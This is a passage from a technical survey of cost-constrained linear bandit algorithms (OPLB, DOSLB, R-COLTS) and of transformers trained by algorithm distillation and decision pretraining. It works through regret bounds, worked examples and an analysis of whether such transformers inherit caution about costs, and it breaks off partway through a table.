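where Δ₀ is the difference in reward between the best action and the safe one. Gangrade and Saligrama describe the factor in front as the "price" of always being safe. If the best action earned 0.80 and the safe one 0.60, with a gap of 0.20 below the limit, the factor would be 2. A good safe action therefore makes caution cheaper, which the factor of 11 in OPLB's analysis does not reflect. The dependence on d is worse than OPLB's by a factor of √d, a loss common to the known fast algorithms for linear bandits. In return, each round needs only linear constraints, where earlier safe methods use curved ones that can slow the calculation tenfold.

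### Optimism about cost as well

Chen and colleagues are instead optimistic about uncertain costs. Their algorithm, DOSLB, permits every action that could plausibly be safe and picks the one with the highest plausible reward. It requires a safe action to exist, but none has to be known in advance. On the A/B record it plays B immediately, because the lower bound on B's cost is below zero. It still rejects C, whose record gives a lower bound of 0.76 on its cost.

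The learner discovers that an action is unsafe by playing it. Suppose B's reward is high enough to keep it attractive and its observed mean cost always equals its true cost. If that cost is 0.50, the lower bound does not pass the limit of 0.30 until B has 47 trials. Starting from four trials, the learner plays B another 43 times and exceeds the limit by 0.20 each time, for a total violation of 8.6. If B's cost is 0.75, the learner drops it at ten trials. The total violation is only 2.7, but each of the six additional plays has a cost two and a half times the limit.

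Chen and colleagues measure performance with two totals over T rounds, one for reward shortfall and one for cost overrun, counting a negative value in any round as zero. They prove that for any algorithm there is a problem where one of these totals is of order √T, even if the alternatives in that problem are clearly worse or clearly unsafe.

The proof uses a single dose x between 0 and 1. Reward equals the dose, cost is ax, and the cost limit is 0.25. The value of a is either 0.495 or 0.505, so the best dose is about 0.505 or 0.495, respectively. With the assumed noise, the learner needs about 10,000 rounds to tell the two cases apart. If it gives a dose of 0.50 during those rounds, it loses about 50 units of reward in the first case and exceeds the limit by a total of 25 in the second. A lower dose reduces the violation but increases the lost reward, and a higher dose does the reverse.

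DOSLB favours reward in this trade-off. Under mild conditions, its regret grows only as log²T, while its total violation grows roughly as d√T. Small overruns account for most of that growth. For any fixed tolerance ε, the total violation beyond τ + ε grows only as log²T, and the algorithm achieves this without taking ε as an input. With a finite list of actions such as A, B and C, both regret and violation grow as log²T, because the learner only has to reject bad actions, not locate an exact dose.

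Chen and colleagues compared DOSLB with Safe-LTS on one problem with two features, over 10,000 rounds and 30 runs. The best safe action earned a reward of 2 per round. Safe-LTS never exceeded the limit of 0.50 but lost more than 7,000 units of reward, about 35 per cent of what was available, because it stayed far inside the safe region. DOSLB lost almost no reward but exceeded the limit by an average of about 0.08 per round. DOSLB's inventors chose this one small problem, so the result doesn't establish how large the difference is on other problems.

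DOSLB's main practical weakness is computation, since even an approximate version must solve (2d)^(m+1) optimisation problems per round when there are m unknown constraints. Gangrade and Saligrama's R-COLTS replaces this search with random sampling. In each round it draws several possible sets of reward and cost parameters, with the number of draws growing with log T. It finds the best permitted action under each draw and plays the one with the highest value. The best of several draws is usually optimistic, though a single draw is not reliably so, and because the reward and cost parameters share the same noise, the optimism covers both together. Their other method, E-COLTS, needs fewer calculations but occasionally plays a fixed set of exploratory actions without checking whether they are safe.

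The main guarantees compare as follows, with logarithmic factors left out.

| Algorithm | What the learner needs | Regret | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPLB | A known safe action | d√T / (τ − c₀) | 0 |
| ROFUL | Actions that scale down to zero | d√T / τ | 0 |
| S-COLTS | A known safe action and a convex set of actions | (1 + Δ₀/(τ − c₀)) × √(d³T) | 0 |
| DOSLB | Some safe action exists | d√T, often much less | d√T |
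| R-COLTS | Some safe action exists | √(d³T) | √(d³T) |

*An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) also allows early violations but constrains the running total of cost, so low-cost rounds offset high-cost ones, as in knapsack bandits. The cumulative violation returns to zero after a number of rounds of order d² log²T / s⁴, where s measures how far below the limit some policy can stay. Halving s makes this period 16 times as long.

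### When each approach is defensible

Chen and colleagues give two reasons for accepting small violations of the cost limit. First, many limits are approximate. A slightly larger drop in a liver score has almost the same effect on a patient, and engineers often build in a margin. Second, the limit applies to mean cost, so some individual outcomes exceed it even when the action counts as safe.

Both arguments support small overruns, but not early trials of an action whose cost is far above the limit. DOSLB allows such trials whenever there is little evidence. Optimism about cost is defensible for a web page that may annoy some visitors, because each mistake is small and the company can reverse it.

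If one violation could do irreversible harm, as when a drug's first dose might kill, the learner should be pessimistic about cost, but it also needs a safe action whose cost is somewhat below the limit. The safety guarantee also depends on the linear model being accurate. If toxicity rises sharply above a certain dose, a straight line fitted to low doses will underestimate the cost of high ones, and the upper bound on cost may be too low.

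OPLB's guarantee of zero violations also allows it to play actions whose expected cost exceeds the limit, because it applies the limit to the policy's average cost before drawing an action. Suppose B earns 0.80 at a cost of 0.75. The best policy under OPLB's constraint plays B about 31 per cent of the time indefinitely, because the mixture's average cost is then exactly the limit of 0.30. OPLB would approach this policy without recording a violation, whereas DOSLB, which applies the limit to each action, would abandon B after ten trials. Averaging over the draw makes sense for the expected load on a server, but in a drug trial it would mean giving nearly a third of the patients a treatment whose expected cost is two and a half times the limit. ROFUL and S-COLTS avoid this by mixing the actions themselves, so each patient receives a smaller dose whose expected cost is within the limit.

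## A transformer trained on the histories of an optimistic algorithm

LinUCB, OPLB and the other algorithms described so far follow formulas that their designers wrote down. A transformer trained by algorithm distillation instead learns from records of a teacher's actions and rewards, which contain no averages, radii or bounds.

### Algorithm distillation

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, introduced the method. They first run the teacher from scratch on many tasks and save every run in full, including the early rounds in which the teacher still chooses badly. They then train a transformer to predict each action from everything that came before it in the same run, by minimising

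loss = − Σ log P(aₜ | actions and rewards before round t).

P is the probability the transformer assigns to the action the teacher took, and the sum is over every round of every saved run.

This loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher's probabilities, not just its most common choice. On the A/B record, Thompson sampling picks B about 32 per cent of the time. If many runs reached this record, B would be the next action in about 32 per cent of them, so the best prediction would give B a probability of about 0.32. If UCB were the teacher, it would always pick B, and the best prediction would be a probability of 1.

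The saved runs have to show learning in progress. When Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer only on runs by experts, it mostly failed to learn new tasks, because runs by agents that have already mastered a task contain almost no exploration to copy. The transformer's input must also be long enough to show the teacher improving. In a navigation task with a hidden goal, near-optimal learning required an input that covered two to four episodes.

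The bandit experiment had ten actions and 100 rounds, with UCB as the teacher. The rewarding actions were odd-numbered 95 per cent of the time during training and even-numbered in the test. The student did nearly as well as UCB on these shifted tasks and better than a network trained directly to earn reward across many tasks.

A transformer can also learn faster than the algorithm whose histories it was trained on. In one navigation task, Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode of the algorithm's runs as training data. The transformer learned to improve as much from one episode as the algorithm had from several.

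### What the imitation theorem guarantees

How closely such a student follows its teacher is the subject of the main theorem by Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*. They measure the difference between the two in round t by the Hellinger distance

Hₜ = √( Σ (√p(a) − √q(a))² ), with the sum running over the actions,

where p(a) and q(a) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to action a. The distance is zero if the two agree completely. Theorem 6 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

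average of (H₁ + … + H_T) ≤ c × T × √R × ( √( log(N T/δ) / n ) + √ε ).

The average is over tasks from the training distribution and the histories the teacher produces in them. On the right, c is a constant and n is the number of training histories. N measures how many different transformers the training could produce, so a larger network needs more data. The term ε measures how far the best of these transformers is from the teacher, and more data cannot reduce it. R measures how much the algorithm that produced the histories differs from the one the student should imitate. In algorithm distillation the two are the same, so R is 1.

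The expected total rewards of the student and teacher differ by at most T times the same expression. To prove this, Lin and colleagues replace the teacher with the student one round at a time. Each replacement affects the total reward only if the two would act differently in that round, but one different action can change every later round, so it may change the total by an amount of order T.

The theorem assumes that training finds the transformer with the lowest loss, which ordinary training may not do. It does not assume that the teacher is optimistic, or even good. Lin and colleagues point out that a student trained on a bad teacher's histories will also perform badly, however many histories there are. For example, an LCB teacher that stopped choosing B after a few unlucky trials would teach its student to do the same.

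### How attention layers can run LinUCB

The term ε is small only if some transformer of the chosen size can reproduce the teacher's rule. Lin and colleagues show how to build one for a slightly softened LinUCB. It gives each action with features x the score

θ̂ · x + β √(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x),

where θ̂ is the estimate of the reward weights and the second term is the confidence radius from the linear bandit algorithms. It then picks actions with probabilities proportional to exp(score / temperature). At a low temperature it nearly always picks the action with the highest score, as LinUCB does. The network works in three stages.

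1. **Estimating the weights.** The estimate θ̂ comes from ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction errors plus a small penalty on large weights. The network starts from θ̂ = 0 and improves it by gradient descent. An attention layer compares a "query" at the current position with a "key" at each earlier position, and uses the results to weight a sum of "values". If the query holds θ̂ and the number 1, and the key for round j holds xⱼ and −rⱼ, their product is θ̂ · xⱼ − rⱼ, the prediction error for that round. The layer multiplies each error by −xⱼ and a step size, then averages over the rounds. Together with a small term for the penalty, this is one step of gradient descent.
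2. **Finding the radius.** The network needs Σ⁻¹x for every available action. This is the vector z that minimises ½ zᵀΣz − z · x, so further gradient steps can find it. The network does this for all actions in parallel. It uses only the features of past actions, since rewards do not affect the radius.
3. **Choosing.** Two more layers calculate θ̂ · x + β √(x · z) and divide it by the temperature. The output layer turns the results into probabilities.

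Suppose the only feature was 1 in both past rounds, and the rewards were 1 and 0. If θ̂ starts at 0, the prediction errors are −1 and 0, so the first step raises θ̂. Later steps bring it close to the average reward of 0.5.

With plain gradient descent, the number of layers would grow in proportion to T. Lin and colleagues use an accelerated version, which carries part of each step over into the next, so the number grows only as √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Such a network can match the log-probabilities of soft LinUCB to any chosen accuracy (Theorem 8). This holds for every history of up to T rounds, whereas Theorem 6 only limits the average error on the teacher's own histories.

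The network in this proof is far larger than the one Lin and colleagues trained. For 200 rounds, five features between −1 and 1 and an error of 0.01 in the weights, their formula gives about 2,000 layers for the first stage alone. The trained network has eight layers, so it cannot be running this calculation at that accuracy. Theorem 8 proves that a transformer can represent LinUCB, but it gives little information about how a trained one makes its choices.

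The proof also works with a minus sign in front of the radius, and the same layers would then compute LCB. With the plus sign and costs instead of rewards, they would compute the upper bound on cost that a safe algorithm compares with its limit.

That comparison is harder to represent than a bonus because its result changes abruptly at the limit. With a limit of 0.30, an action passes if its upper bound is 0.299 but fails if it is 0.301. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) prove in *Agentic In-Context Learning* that transformers can approximate a wide class of interactive learners, but only if the learner's scores change gradually as its record changes. For rules with abrupt choices, they either soften the rule or leave out histories close to the point where the choice switches. A softened cost test would give some probability to actions whose upper bound is slightly above the limit.

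### Regret in theory and in an experiment

Theorem 9 combines the two results. For a student trained on soft LinUCB, with d features, the expected regret is at most of order

d√T log T + T² √( log(N T/δ) / n ).

The first term is LinUCB's own regret, and the second comes from imperfect imitation. For K actions, log N can be as large as order T^3.5 d² K³. Up to constants and logarithms, n must be about T^6.5 K³ for the second term to be as small as the first. With 200 rounds and ten actions, that is about 10¹⁸ histories.

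Lin and colleagues trained the transformer on 100,000 histories. Each history came from LinUCB playing a linear bandit with five features and ten actions for 200 rounds. They drew the hidden weights uniformly between 0 and 1 and the features between −1 and 1, and added noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 to each reward. They then ran the trained transformer on 500 new bandits from the same distribution.

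The student's regret was close to LinUCB's and lower than that of Thompson sampling or of always picking the action with the highest estimated reward. Lin and colleagues suggest that the small gap to LinUCB comes from the size of the network. In a simpler test with five separate actions and rewards of 0 or 1, the student's regret curve matched that of its UCB teacher.

The transformer therefore did far better than the theorem guarantees, as often happens with worst-case bounds. Its advantage over Thompson sampling is less informative, because Thompson sampling assumed normally distributed weights in the linear bandit when the true weights were uniform. The comparison with the plain-estimate rule is more informative. That rule lost less reward than the transformer in the early rounds, but its loss per round never fell to zero because it sometimes settled on the wrong action. The transformer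 kept exploring long enough to avoid this.

### Shifted tasks and longer runs

In early experiments, Lin and colleagues found that their students did not generalise well to shifted reward distributions or to more rounds than the training runs had. This is consistent with Theorem 6, which covers only tasks like those in training.

Laskin and colleagues' bandit result seems to contradict this, but the shift between their training and test tasks was milder. Tasks that favoured even-numbered actions already made up about 5 per cent of the training set, and the test raised their share to about 95 per cent. If the student's imitation error in each kind of task stays the same, this change can multiply the average error by at most 19. No such limit applies to rewards or run lengths that never occurred in training.

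Wu, Wang and Yao also distilled UCB, for bandits with rewards of 0 or 1, and tested the student on longer runs. Its choices deteriorated less than those of a student trained on Q-learning, a standard method for multi-step tasks. They connect this with the record UCB needs, which consists of trial counts and reward totals. Each new round adds to these numbers, while a Q-learning update also depends on earlier estimates.

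### What changes with a cautious teacher

Theorem 6 would apply equally if the teacher were OPLB or Conservative UCB. A search in October 2026 found no experiment that distils a conservative or safe bandit algorithm.

Lin and colleagues do not study costs, so the bound that follows is an inference from their proof. The proof compares student and teacher on any bounded quantity, not only on total reward. Let that quantity be the number of violations in a run, which is at most T. Whether an action violates the limit depends on the task's true costs as well as on the history, but this does no harm, because the comparison works within each task before averaging over tasks. The student's expected number of violations therefore exceeds the teacher's by at most

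c × T² × ( √( log(N T/δ) / n ) + √ε ).

The same argument gives a version that is easier to use. Let pₜ be the average probability that the student departs from the teacher's choice in round t, when both have the same history and their random draws match as closely as possible. The probability of a departure somewhere in the run is then at most p₁ + … + p_T. A departure in round t can affect that round and all later ones, which gives

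expected extra violations ≤ Σ pₜ × (T − t + 1).

If a run has 200 rounds and the student departs from the teacher with probability 0.001 in each, up to 20 per cent of runs may contain a departure. If each departure causes a single violation and the student then returns to the teacher's behaviour, there are at most 0.2 extra violations per run on average. If every later round is also a violation, the bound rises to about 20. An error rate of 0.001 may hardly affect reward, but it could mean that the student violates the limit in up to one run in five even when the teacher never does.

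These are averages over tasks, so they guarantee nothing about a particular task. An average of 0.001 could mean that the student imitates its teacher perfectly in 99 per cent of tasks and departs with probability 0.1 per round in the other 1 per cent, where almost every run of 200 rounds would contain a departure. The average over rounds has the same weakness. A student could copy its teacher exactly in 199 rounds and have a 20 per cent chance of error in the one round where the cost test decides the choice.

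A student may also find it harder to recover after departing from a cautious teacher. Once the student takes an action the teacher would have refused, its input contains a history the teacher never produces, so the training data give no example of what to do next. Histories from an optimistic teacher at least include many bad actions and the teacher's return to better ones.

A safe teacher can also produce an unsafe student if the student's record leaves out the costs. Suppose B is safe in half of the tasks and dangerous in the other half, and the teacher picks it only after observed costs have shown that it is safe. If the student sees only rewards, and the rewards are the same in both halves, Theorem 6 applies to the teacher's average behaviour given that record, so the student would learn to pick B half of the time in both safe and dangerous tasks.

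The length of the record matters too. Conservative UCB might try B after 100 plays of A but not after 20, and a student that sees only the last 20 rounds would have the same input in both cases if A filled those rounds. (Laskin and colleagues train on sections of the teacher's runs because long inputs are expensive.)

Shortening the histories to speed up learning carries a similar risk. In the cost example, a pessimistic teacher can play B freely only after 47 trials of it. If the training data kept only every tenth round, the teacher would appear to accept B after about five trials. The student could then learn to accept B after five actual trials, when the upper bound on its cost is still above 0.70.

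### Why equal regret does not identify the rule

A student can match UCB's regret without following UCB. Regret adds up the reward lost over all the choices in a run, and most of those choices are easy. Late in a run, UCB, LCB, Thompson sampling and the plain average usually all pick the action that has done best so far. A student could also explore at different times from UCB and lose the same amount of reward.

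Wu, Wang and Yao instead compare a trained model with candidate rules on selected histories where the rules disagree. For each history and rule, they take half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's action probabilities and the rule's. This distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the model and the rule never pick the same action. They average the distance over the histories.

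Suppose every pair of candidate rules is at least Δ apart, and the model is within e of one rule. The model is then at least Δ − e from every other rule, so if Δ is greater than 2e, that one rule is the closest. The method finds the closest rule on the list, but it does not show how the network makes its choices, and the right rule may not be on the list.

UCB, LCB and the plain average can't all make different choices between A and B, but they can if we add a third action, D.

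| | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 100 | 4 | 25 |
| Successes | 60 | 2 | 16 |
| Observed mean reward | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Upper bound on reward | 0.74 | 1.18 | 0.91 |
| Lower bound on reward | 0.46 | −0.18 | 0.37 |

UCB picks B, LCB picks A and the plain average picks D. The bounds use the 95 per cent radius, but the three choices are the same for any radius of the form c/√n with c above about 0.47. Thompson sampling picks D about half the time and each of the others about a quarter of the time. It is therefore about 0.5 away from the plain average, and no two of the four rules are closer than that. A model within 0.25 of one rule is therefore closer to that rule than to any other.

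With only one record, we can't rule out that a model picks B simply because it has tried B least. To check, we can give B more trials while keeping its average at 0.50. With the 95 per cent radius, UCB still picks B at 10 trials and has switched to D by 12. With the √(1/n) radius that Lin and colleagues use, UCB has already switched by 10. A model that always picks the least-tried action would stay with B until B had about as many trials as D. We can therefore also use the switching point to estimate the size of the model's exploration bonus.

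The candidate rules need exact definitions, because the same name can cover different formulas. The UCB formula printed in *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) gives the same bonus to every action that has been tried, presumably because of a misprint. Taken literally, the formula makes the same choices as the plain average once every action has been tried. Lee and colleagues restrict their plain-average rule to actions that appear in the data, and note that this makes it behave somewhat like LCB. Test histories should therefore include at least one trial of every action.

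A harder problem is that a UCB teacher would almost never produce the record in the table, because it would have returned to B long before A reached 100 trials. Each pick usually lowers the chosen action's upper bound, so the upper bounds of all actions stay roughly equal. If they all equal U, an action with radius r has an average of U − r and a lower bound of U − 2r, so the action with the smallest radius has both the highest average and the highest lower bound. On UCB's own histories, choosing by the plain average and choosing by LCB therefore nearly always give the same action after the opening rounds.

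The test should therefore have two parts. The first would use rounds from UCB's own histories in which UCB does not pick the action with the highest average. This would show whether the student has learned to explore when its teacher does. The second would use artificial records like the one in the table, for which Theorem 6 gives no guarantee. A student that passed only the first part would copy UCB well in ordinary use, but no one could rely on it to act like UCB when its input begins with data from another source.

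Examining the network's internal states may not settle the question either. In another experiment, Wu, Wang and Yao trained models by reward, without a teacher, to guess a hidden answer after paying for noisy clues. Models rewarded only for the final result acted most like the optimal planner, while those rewarded for the immediate progress from each clue acted most like a rule that looks one step ahead. Yet when they tried to read the models' beliefs about the answer from their internal states, the errors were similar for both groups. By the same reasoning, finding trial counts or a confidence radius inside a bandit student would not show whether it adds the radius to its estimates or subtracts it.

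That experiment also had costs, but it did not test caution about them, because the model's input listed the price of each clue and the rules of the task allowed only clues that fitted the remaining budget. A test of caution needs costs that the student has to learn from experience and a limit that it can break. The limit should also vary between training tasks, because a student trained under a single limit could copy its teacher perfectly without using the limit's value.

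## A transformer trained to predict the best action

A transformer trained by algorithm distillation learns to explore by imitating a teacher algorithm. The decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) of Lee and colleagues needs no teacher, because it predicts a task's best action instead of a teacher's next action. Its training records can come from random choices, so they need not contain sensible exploration. The trained model still explores about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling, but a small change in how the records are collected makes it behave more like LCB.

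### Training data and loss

For a bandit, producing one training example takes three steps:

1. Draw a task, which means a true mean reward for each action.
2. Collect a record D of n actions and rewards in that task, by any method.
3. Find the action a* with the highest true mean and attach it to the record as the label.

The last step is easy in a simulation, where the designer knows the true means. Otherwise, the designer can run a good learning algorithm on each training task for a long time and use the action it settles on.

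The transformer then minimises

loss = − Σ log P(a* | the first j entries of D), with the sum running over j from 1 to n and over all examples.

The transformer's training target is always the best action, a*, even when the record has only a few entries, which are far too little evidence to identify it. In algorithm distillation, the target is instead the teacher's next action, so it changes from round to round. Lin and colleagues treat both methods as cases of one framework, and in both, the rule for choosing the target doesn't depend on the algorithm that collected the record.

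### Why this amounts to posterior sampling

Many different training tasks could have produced the A/B record. If rewards are 0 or 1 and all means are equally likely beforehand, B is the better action in about 32 per cent of these tasks. The transformer sees the same input in all of them, so it has to give the same prediction, and the loss is lowest when it gives B a probability of 0.32. DPT learns this probability from the variety of tasks, whereas a student of a Thompson sampling teacher would learn it from the teacher's random draws.

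Drawing an action from these probabilities is therefore the same as Thompson sampling. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes the model as implicitly forming a posterior distribution over tasks, sampling one task from it and following that task's best policy. The network only has to output the probabilities that these three steps would produce, so it doesn't have to carry them out.

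DPT acts with exactly the same probabilities as posterior sampling with the training tasks as its prior if three conditions hold (Theorem 1). The transformer must fit the training distribution perfectly, the training records must cover every history the model can encounter, and the method that collected the records must not have used hidden knowledge of the task.

For multi-step tasks, Lee and colleagues add the episode's earlier states and actions to the model's input to keep its actions consistent within an episode. Suppose a goal is equally likely to be at the left or right end of a corridor. An agent using posterior sampling draws one possibility at the start of the episode and walks to that end. A model that made a new draw at each step would keep turning round. During training, the earlier actions in the input are always optimal, so a step to the left means that the goal is on the left.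 The model therefore learns to follow one step to the left with more steps to the left. The theorem covers this version. The experiments on multi-step tasks use a simpler model that lacks the extra input and only approximates posterior sampling.

The equivalence also gives DPT the regret guarantees of posterior sampling. In tasks with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, its expected regret over K episodes is at most of order

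C × H^(3/2) × S × √(AK),

leaving out logarithmic factors. C is the largest factor by which any task is more common in deployment than in training. If a deployment task could never have occurred in training, C is infinite and the bound is useless.

### The bandit experiments

Lee and colleagues trained a small four-layer transformer on bandits with five actions. They drew each action's mean uniformly between 0 and 1 and added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to each reward. The records had up to 500 steps. For each record, they drew random frequencies for the five actions and gave extra weight to one action picked at random, so some records were balanced and others consisted mostly of one action. They generated 100,000 examples and kept a fifth for validation.

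They tested the model on 200 new bandits in two modes. In the online mode, the record starts empty and the model draws each action from its output probabilities. Over 500 rounds, its regret was about the same as that of UCB and Thompson sampling. This also held at noise levels that were absent from training, and the model still did well when the rewards were 0 or 1.

Offline, the model receives a fixed record and takes the action with the highest output probability. Here it did better than the plain average and LCB, and about as well as Thompson sampling. LCB had no advantage because the extra weight in these records went to a random action. Actions with few trials were therefore no more likely to be bad than others, and LCB often missed the best action by avoiding them.

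Another experiment used bandits with ten actions whose rewards depended on two hidden features. The training data came from a version of Thompson sampling that treated the actions as unrelated. DPT clearly outperformed that algorithm and nearly matched LinUCB, which was given the features. A model trained to imitate the algorithm would not be expected to improve on it in this way. DPT could improve on it because its labels came from the true means, and predicting them well requires using trials of one action to learn about the others.

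### The most likely action is not the cautious one

On the A/B record, the offline mode picks A, which has a 68 per cent chance of being the best. LCB, the pessimistic rule, also picks A, but the two differ on the record with the third action, D. There the offline mode picks D because it is the most likely to be the best, at about 50 per cent. The plain average also picks D, while LCB still picks A.

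The offline mode can even favour the action with the least evidence. Suppose four actions each have A's record, 60 successes in 100 trials, and one has B's, 2 successes in 4. One of the four is probably the best, but because their records are identical, each has only about a 19 per cent chance of being the best, compared with about 24 per cent for B. An ideal DPT would therefore pick B, although B has the lowest expected reward of the five. Taking the action most likely to be the best makes the choice deterministic, but it doesn't penalise uncertainty.

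### How closely a trained model follows the theorem

Because different rules can produce equal regret, *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether the transformer does posterior sampling, using the same kind of five-action bandit and two others. In these bandits, a posterior sampler's probabilities depend only on each action's number of trials and total reward. Neither sorting the record nor replacing an action's individual rewards with others that have the same total can change those probabilities.

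Chen and colleagues made these changes to records from 5,000 tasks at each record length. DPT's average probabilities shifted every time. In the five-action bandits with normal noise, all the p-values were below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but with so many records, even a small shift can produce a very small p-value. The altered records were also unlike those in training. Sorting put all the low rewards first, and the replacement rewards varied about twice as much as real ones. A model could be accurate on ordinary records and still fail on these. A version of DPT that could not detect order still failed when the rewards were replaced, so sensitivity to order does not fully explain the failures.

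They also tested whether a model's probabilities stay the same on average when it adds its own simulated future to the record, as a posterior sampler's must. DPT doesn't predict rewards, so they built two variants that do. DPT′ predicts the best action and that action's reward. It failed in every setting, but this is weak evidence because even a perfect DPT′ can fail. Suppose B has a 30 per cent chance of being the best action, and one trial of B would show whether it is. DPT′ simulates a trial of B 30 per cent of the time, always with the reward B would have if it were the best. Every simulated trial of B therefore indicates that B is the best, and B's average probability rises from 30 to 51 per cent.

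The other variant, GDPT, avoids this flaw because it learns to predict the next action and reward in Thompson sampling histories. It failed in all but two settings, even though its regret on the five-action bandits with normal noise was close to Thompson sampling's. So trained models approach the theorem's ideal in performance but don't match it choice by choice.

A transformer that departs from the ideal of posterior sampling does not always earn less reward. In *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*, a transformer trained on optimal actions was sometimes greedier than posterior sampling and had lower regret in short runs. It still explored more than a rule that averages the best actions of all tasks consistent with the history so far.

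### Expert data and the turn to pessimism

Real records often come from people or programs that already knew something about the task. To imitate this, Lee and colleagues trained a second model, DPT-Exp, on data that differed from DPT's only in giving extra weight to the best action instead of a random one. They then tested both models on new records in which the expert made 0, 50 or 100 per cent of the choices. DPT still performed like Thompson sampling, while DPT-Exp performed like LCB and did well on the expert-biased records.

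The two models had the same architecture, loss and distribution of tasks, and in both cases the label was the best action. To see why they differ, consider how likely each task is once the record is known. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to

(how common the task is) × (how likely these rewards are in it) × (how likely the collector was to choose these actions in it).

If the collector knew only what was already in the record, the last factor is the same for every task and cancels out. Lee and colleagues call such data compliant. Random choices are compliant, as are those of UCB, Thompson sampling and LCB. By Proposition 6.4, all compliant methods of collection lead to the same predictions if they can produce the same set of records. Training DPT on data from a cautious collector such as LCB therefore doesn't make it cautious, whereas algorithm distillation with LCB as the teacher would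 train a model to act like LCB.

An expert's choices are not compliant, because the expert knew which action was best. The last factor therefore stays in the formula, and an action the expert rarely tried is probably a bad one.

Suppose that in the expert-biased training data, an action tried in only 4 of 104 trials is the best one in 1 case out of 20. This divides the odds in favour of B by 19.

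| B's successes in 4 trials | Chance that B is best, compliant data | Chance that B is best, expert-biased data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | 66% | 9% |

With three successes in four trials, B has an average of 0.75, and choosing by the plain average would favor B. LCB would stay with A because four trials give a poor estimate of B, whose lower bound is only 0.07. The model trained on expert-biased data would also stay with A, but because someone who knew the task mostly avoided B.

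The same reasoning could make a model look optimistic. If the collectors had avoided the best action, so that the rarely tried action was the best in 19 cases out of 20, B would have a 90 per cent chance of being the best with only two successes in four trials. The model would then pick B, as UCB does. The model counts few trials against an action only if rarely tried actions tended to be worse in its training data.

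The experiment only partly supports the resemblance to LCB, because it compares average performance at three levels of expert bias, not individual choices. It also measures only reward, and its expert favours the action with the highest reward, however harmful. If the actions were A, B and a dangerous but high-reward C, the expert's records would be mostly C, and DPT-Exp would pick C with great confidence.

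### Using an expert-trained model online

A model trained on expert-biased records may do badly when it collects its own data. It has learned to treat an action's frequency as evidence that the action is good, but online it chooses the actions itself. A few lucky rewards could lead it to repeat a poor action, and it would then treat each repetition as further evidence that the action is the best.

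Yang and Chen (2025), in *In-Context Curiosity*, warn of such early commitment to a wrong action. They trained DPT on two kinds of bandit data, one exploratory and the other with long, expert-biased records, and ran it online with increasingly noisy rewards. They also trained a variant with a second network that predicts each action's mean reward. During training, the variant earns a bonus for giving probability to actions whose mean reward this network predicts badly. The variant's regret rose more slowly with noise than DPT's, especially with the expert-biased data, but this advantage faded at the highest noise levels.

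Yang and Chen present these as preliminary results. The expert-biased records were deliberately longer than the others, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of expert bias from that of length. The bonus depends on errors in predicting reward, so it would not steer the model away from actions with uncertain costs.

### When nobody knows the best action

DPT needs optimal actions as training labels, which limits where it can be used. In a navigation task with a hidden goal, Lee and colleagues instead took both the records and the labels from a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The resulting model did about as well as one trained with true optimal actions.

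Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026), in *Vintix II*, took a similar approach at a much larger scale. They trained a model with 928 million parameters on 209 tasks, including robot control, building heating and driving. To collect the records, they added varying amounts of noise to a trained demonstrator's actions and used the demonstrator's own actions as labels. On new tasks, with a fixed record of demonstrations as input, the model reached 78 to 102 per cent of the demonstrator's performance in four of the ten domains.

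Polubarov and colleagues say their method preserves posterior sampling, but their records are probably not compliant. The demonstrator had already learned each task, so its choices contain information about the task beyond the observed rewards, just as the expert's did in DPT-Exp. The tests with demonstrations do not show whether the method preserves posterior sampling, since a model could do well on them by continuing what the demonstrator did.

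Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, drop the optimal labels altogether. Their Decision Importance Transformer, DIT, learns to predict the actions that appear in the records, but gives more weight to the better ones. The weight of an action is

exp(advantage / η),

where the advantage is how much better the action is than the average choice of the policy that collected the record. Two further transformers estimate it from the rewards. The ideal result is a policy that plays each action with a probability proportional to its share in the original policy times this weight.

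For example, suppose the original policy plays an action worth 0.60 in 90 per cent of rounds and one worth 0.80 in the other 10 per cent. Its average is 0.62, so the advantages are −0.02 and 0.18. With η = 1, the better action's share rises from 10 to only 12 per cent, but with η = 0.1 it rises to 45 per cent. A large η keeps the new policy close to the old one, which is a further form of caution. An action that the old policy never took keeps a probability of zero, however promising it may be.

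Dong and colleagues tested DIT on linear bandits with 20 actions. Online, it had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling and did only slightly worse than DPT, which was trained on optimal action labels. They note that the policies that collected the training data must earn reasonable rewards, since purely random behaviour is very unlikely to find good actions without other information.

This dependence on past behaviour could improve safety if the people who produced the records avoided dangerous actions. But the weights don't depend on cost. If the original policy occasionally played action C, C's high reward would increase its share.

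### Labelling the best safe action

The obvious way to make DPT safe is to list costs in the record, state the cost limit, and use the best safe action as the label. The best safe action is the one with the highest reward among those whose true cost is within the limit. Lee and colleagues do not study this, so what follows is an inference from the argument behind Theorem 1.

The model would learn the probability that each action is the best safe one. Suppose A is known to be safe. B has a 70 per cent chance of being unsafe, and if it is safe, it is better than A. B then has a 30 per cent chance of being the best safe action, so posterior sampling plays it in 30 per cent of rounds. The chance of a violation in the next round is

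0.30 × 0.70 = 21 per cent.

Drawing a world in which B is safe doesn't make B any safer.

The rate of violations would fall over time, because each play of B gives the model information about B's cost. If one trial revealed the true cost, the model would stop playing an unsafe B after one violation. Even then, the chance of at least one violation within ten rounds would be 68 per cent.

Taking the most likely action avoids B in this example because A has a 70 per cent chance of being the best safe action. But this no longer works if the example changes slightly. In each case below, any untested action, including B, is better than the known safe actions if it is safe.

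| Situation | Chance of violation when sampling | Chance of violation with the most likely action |
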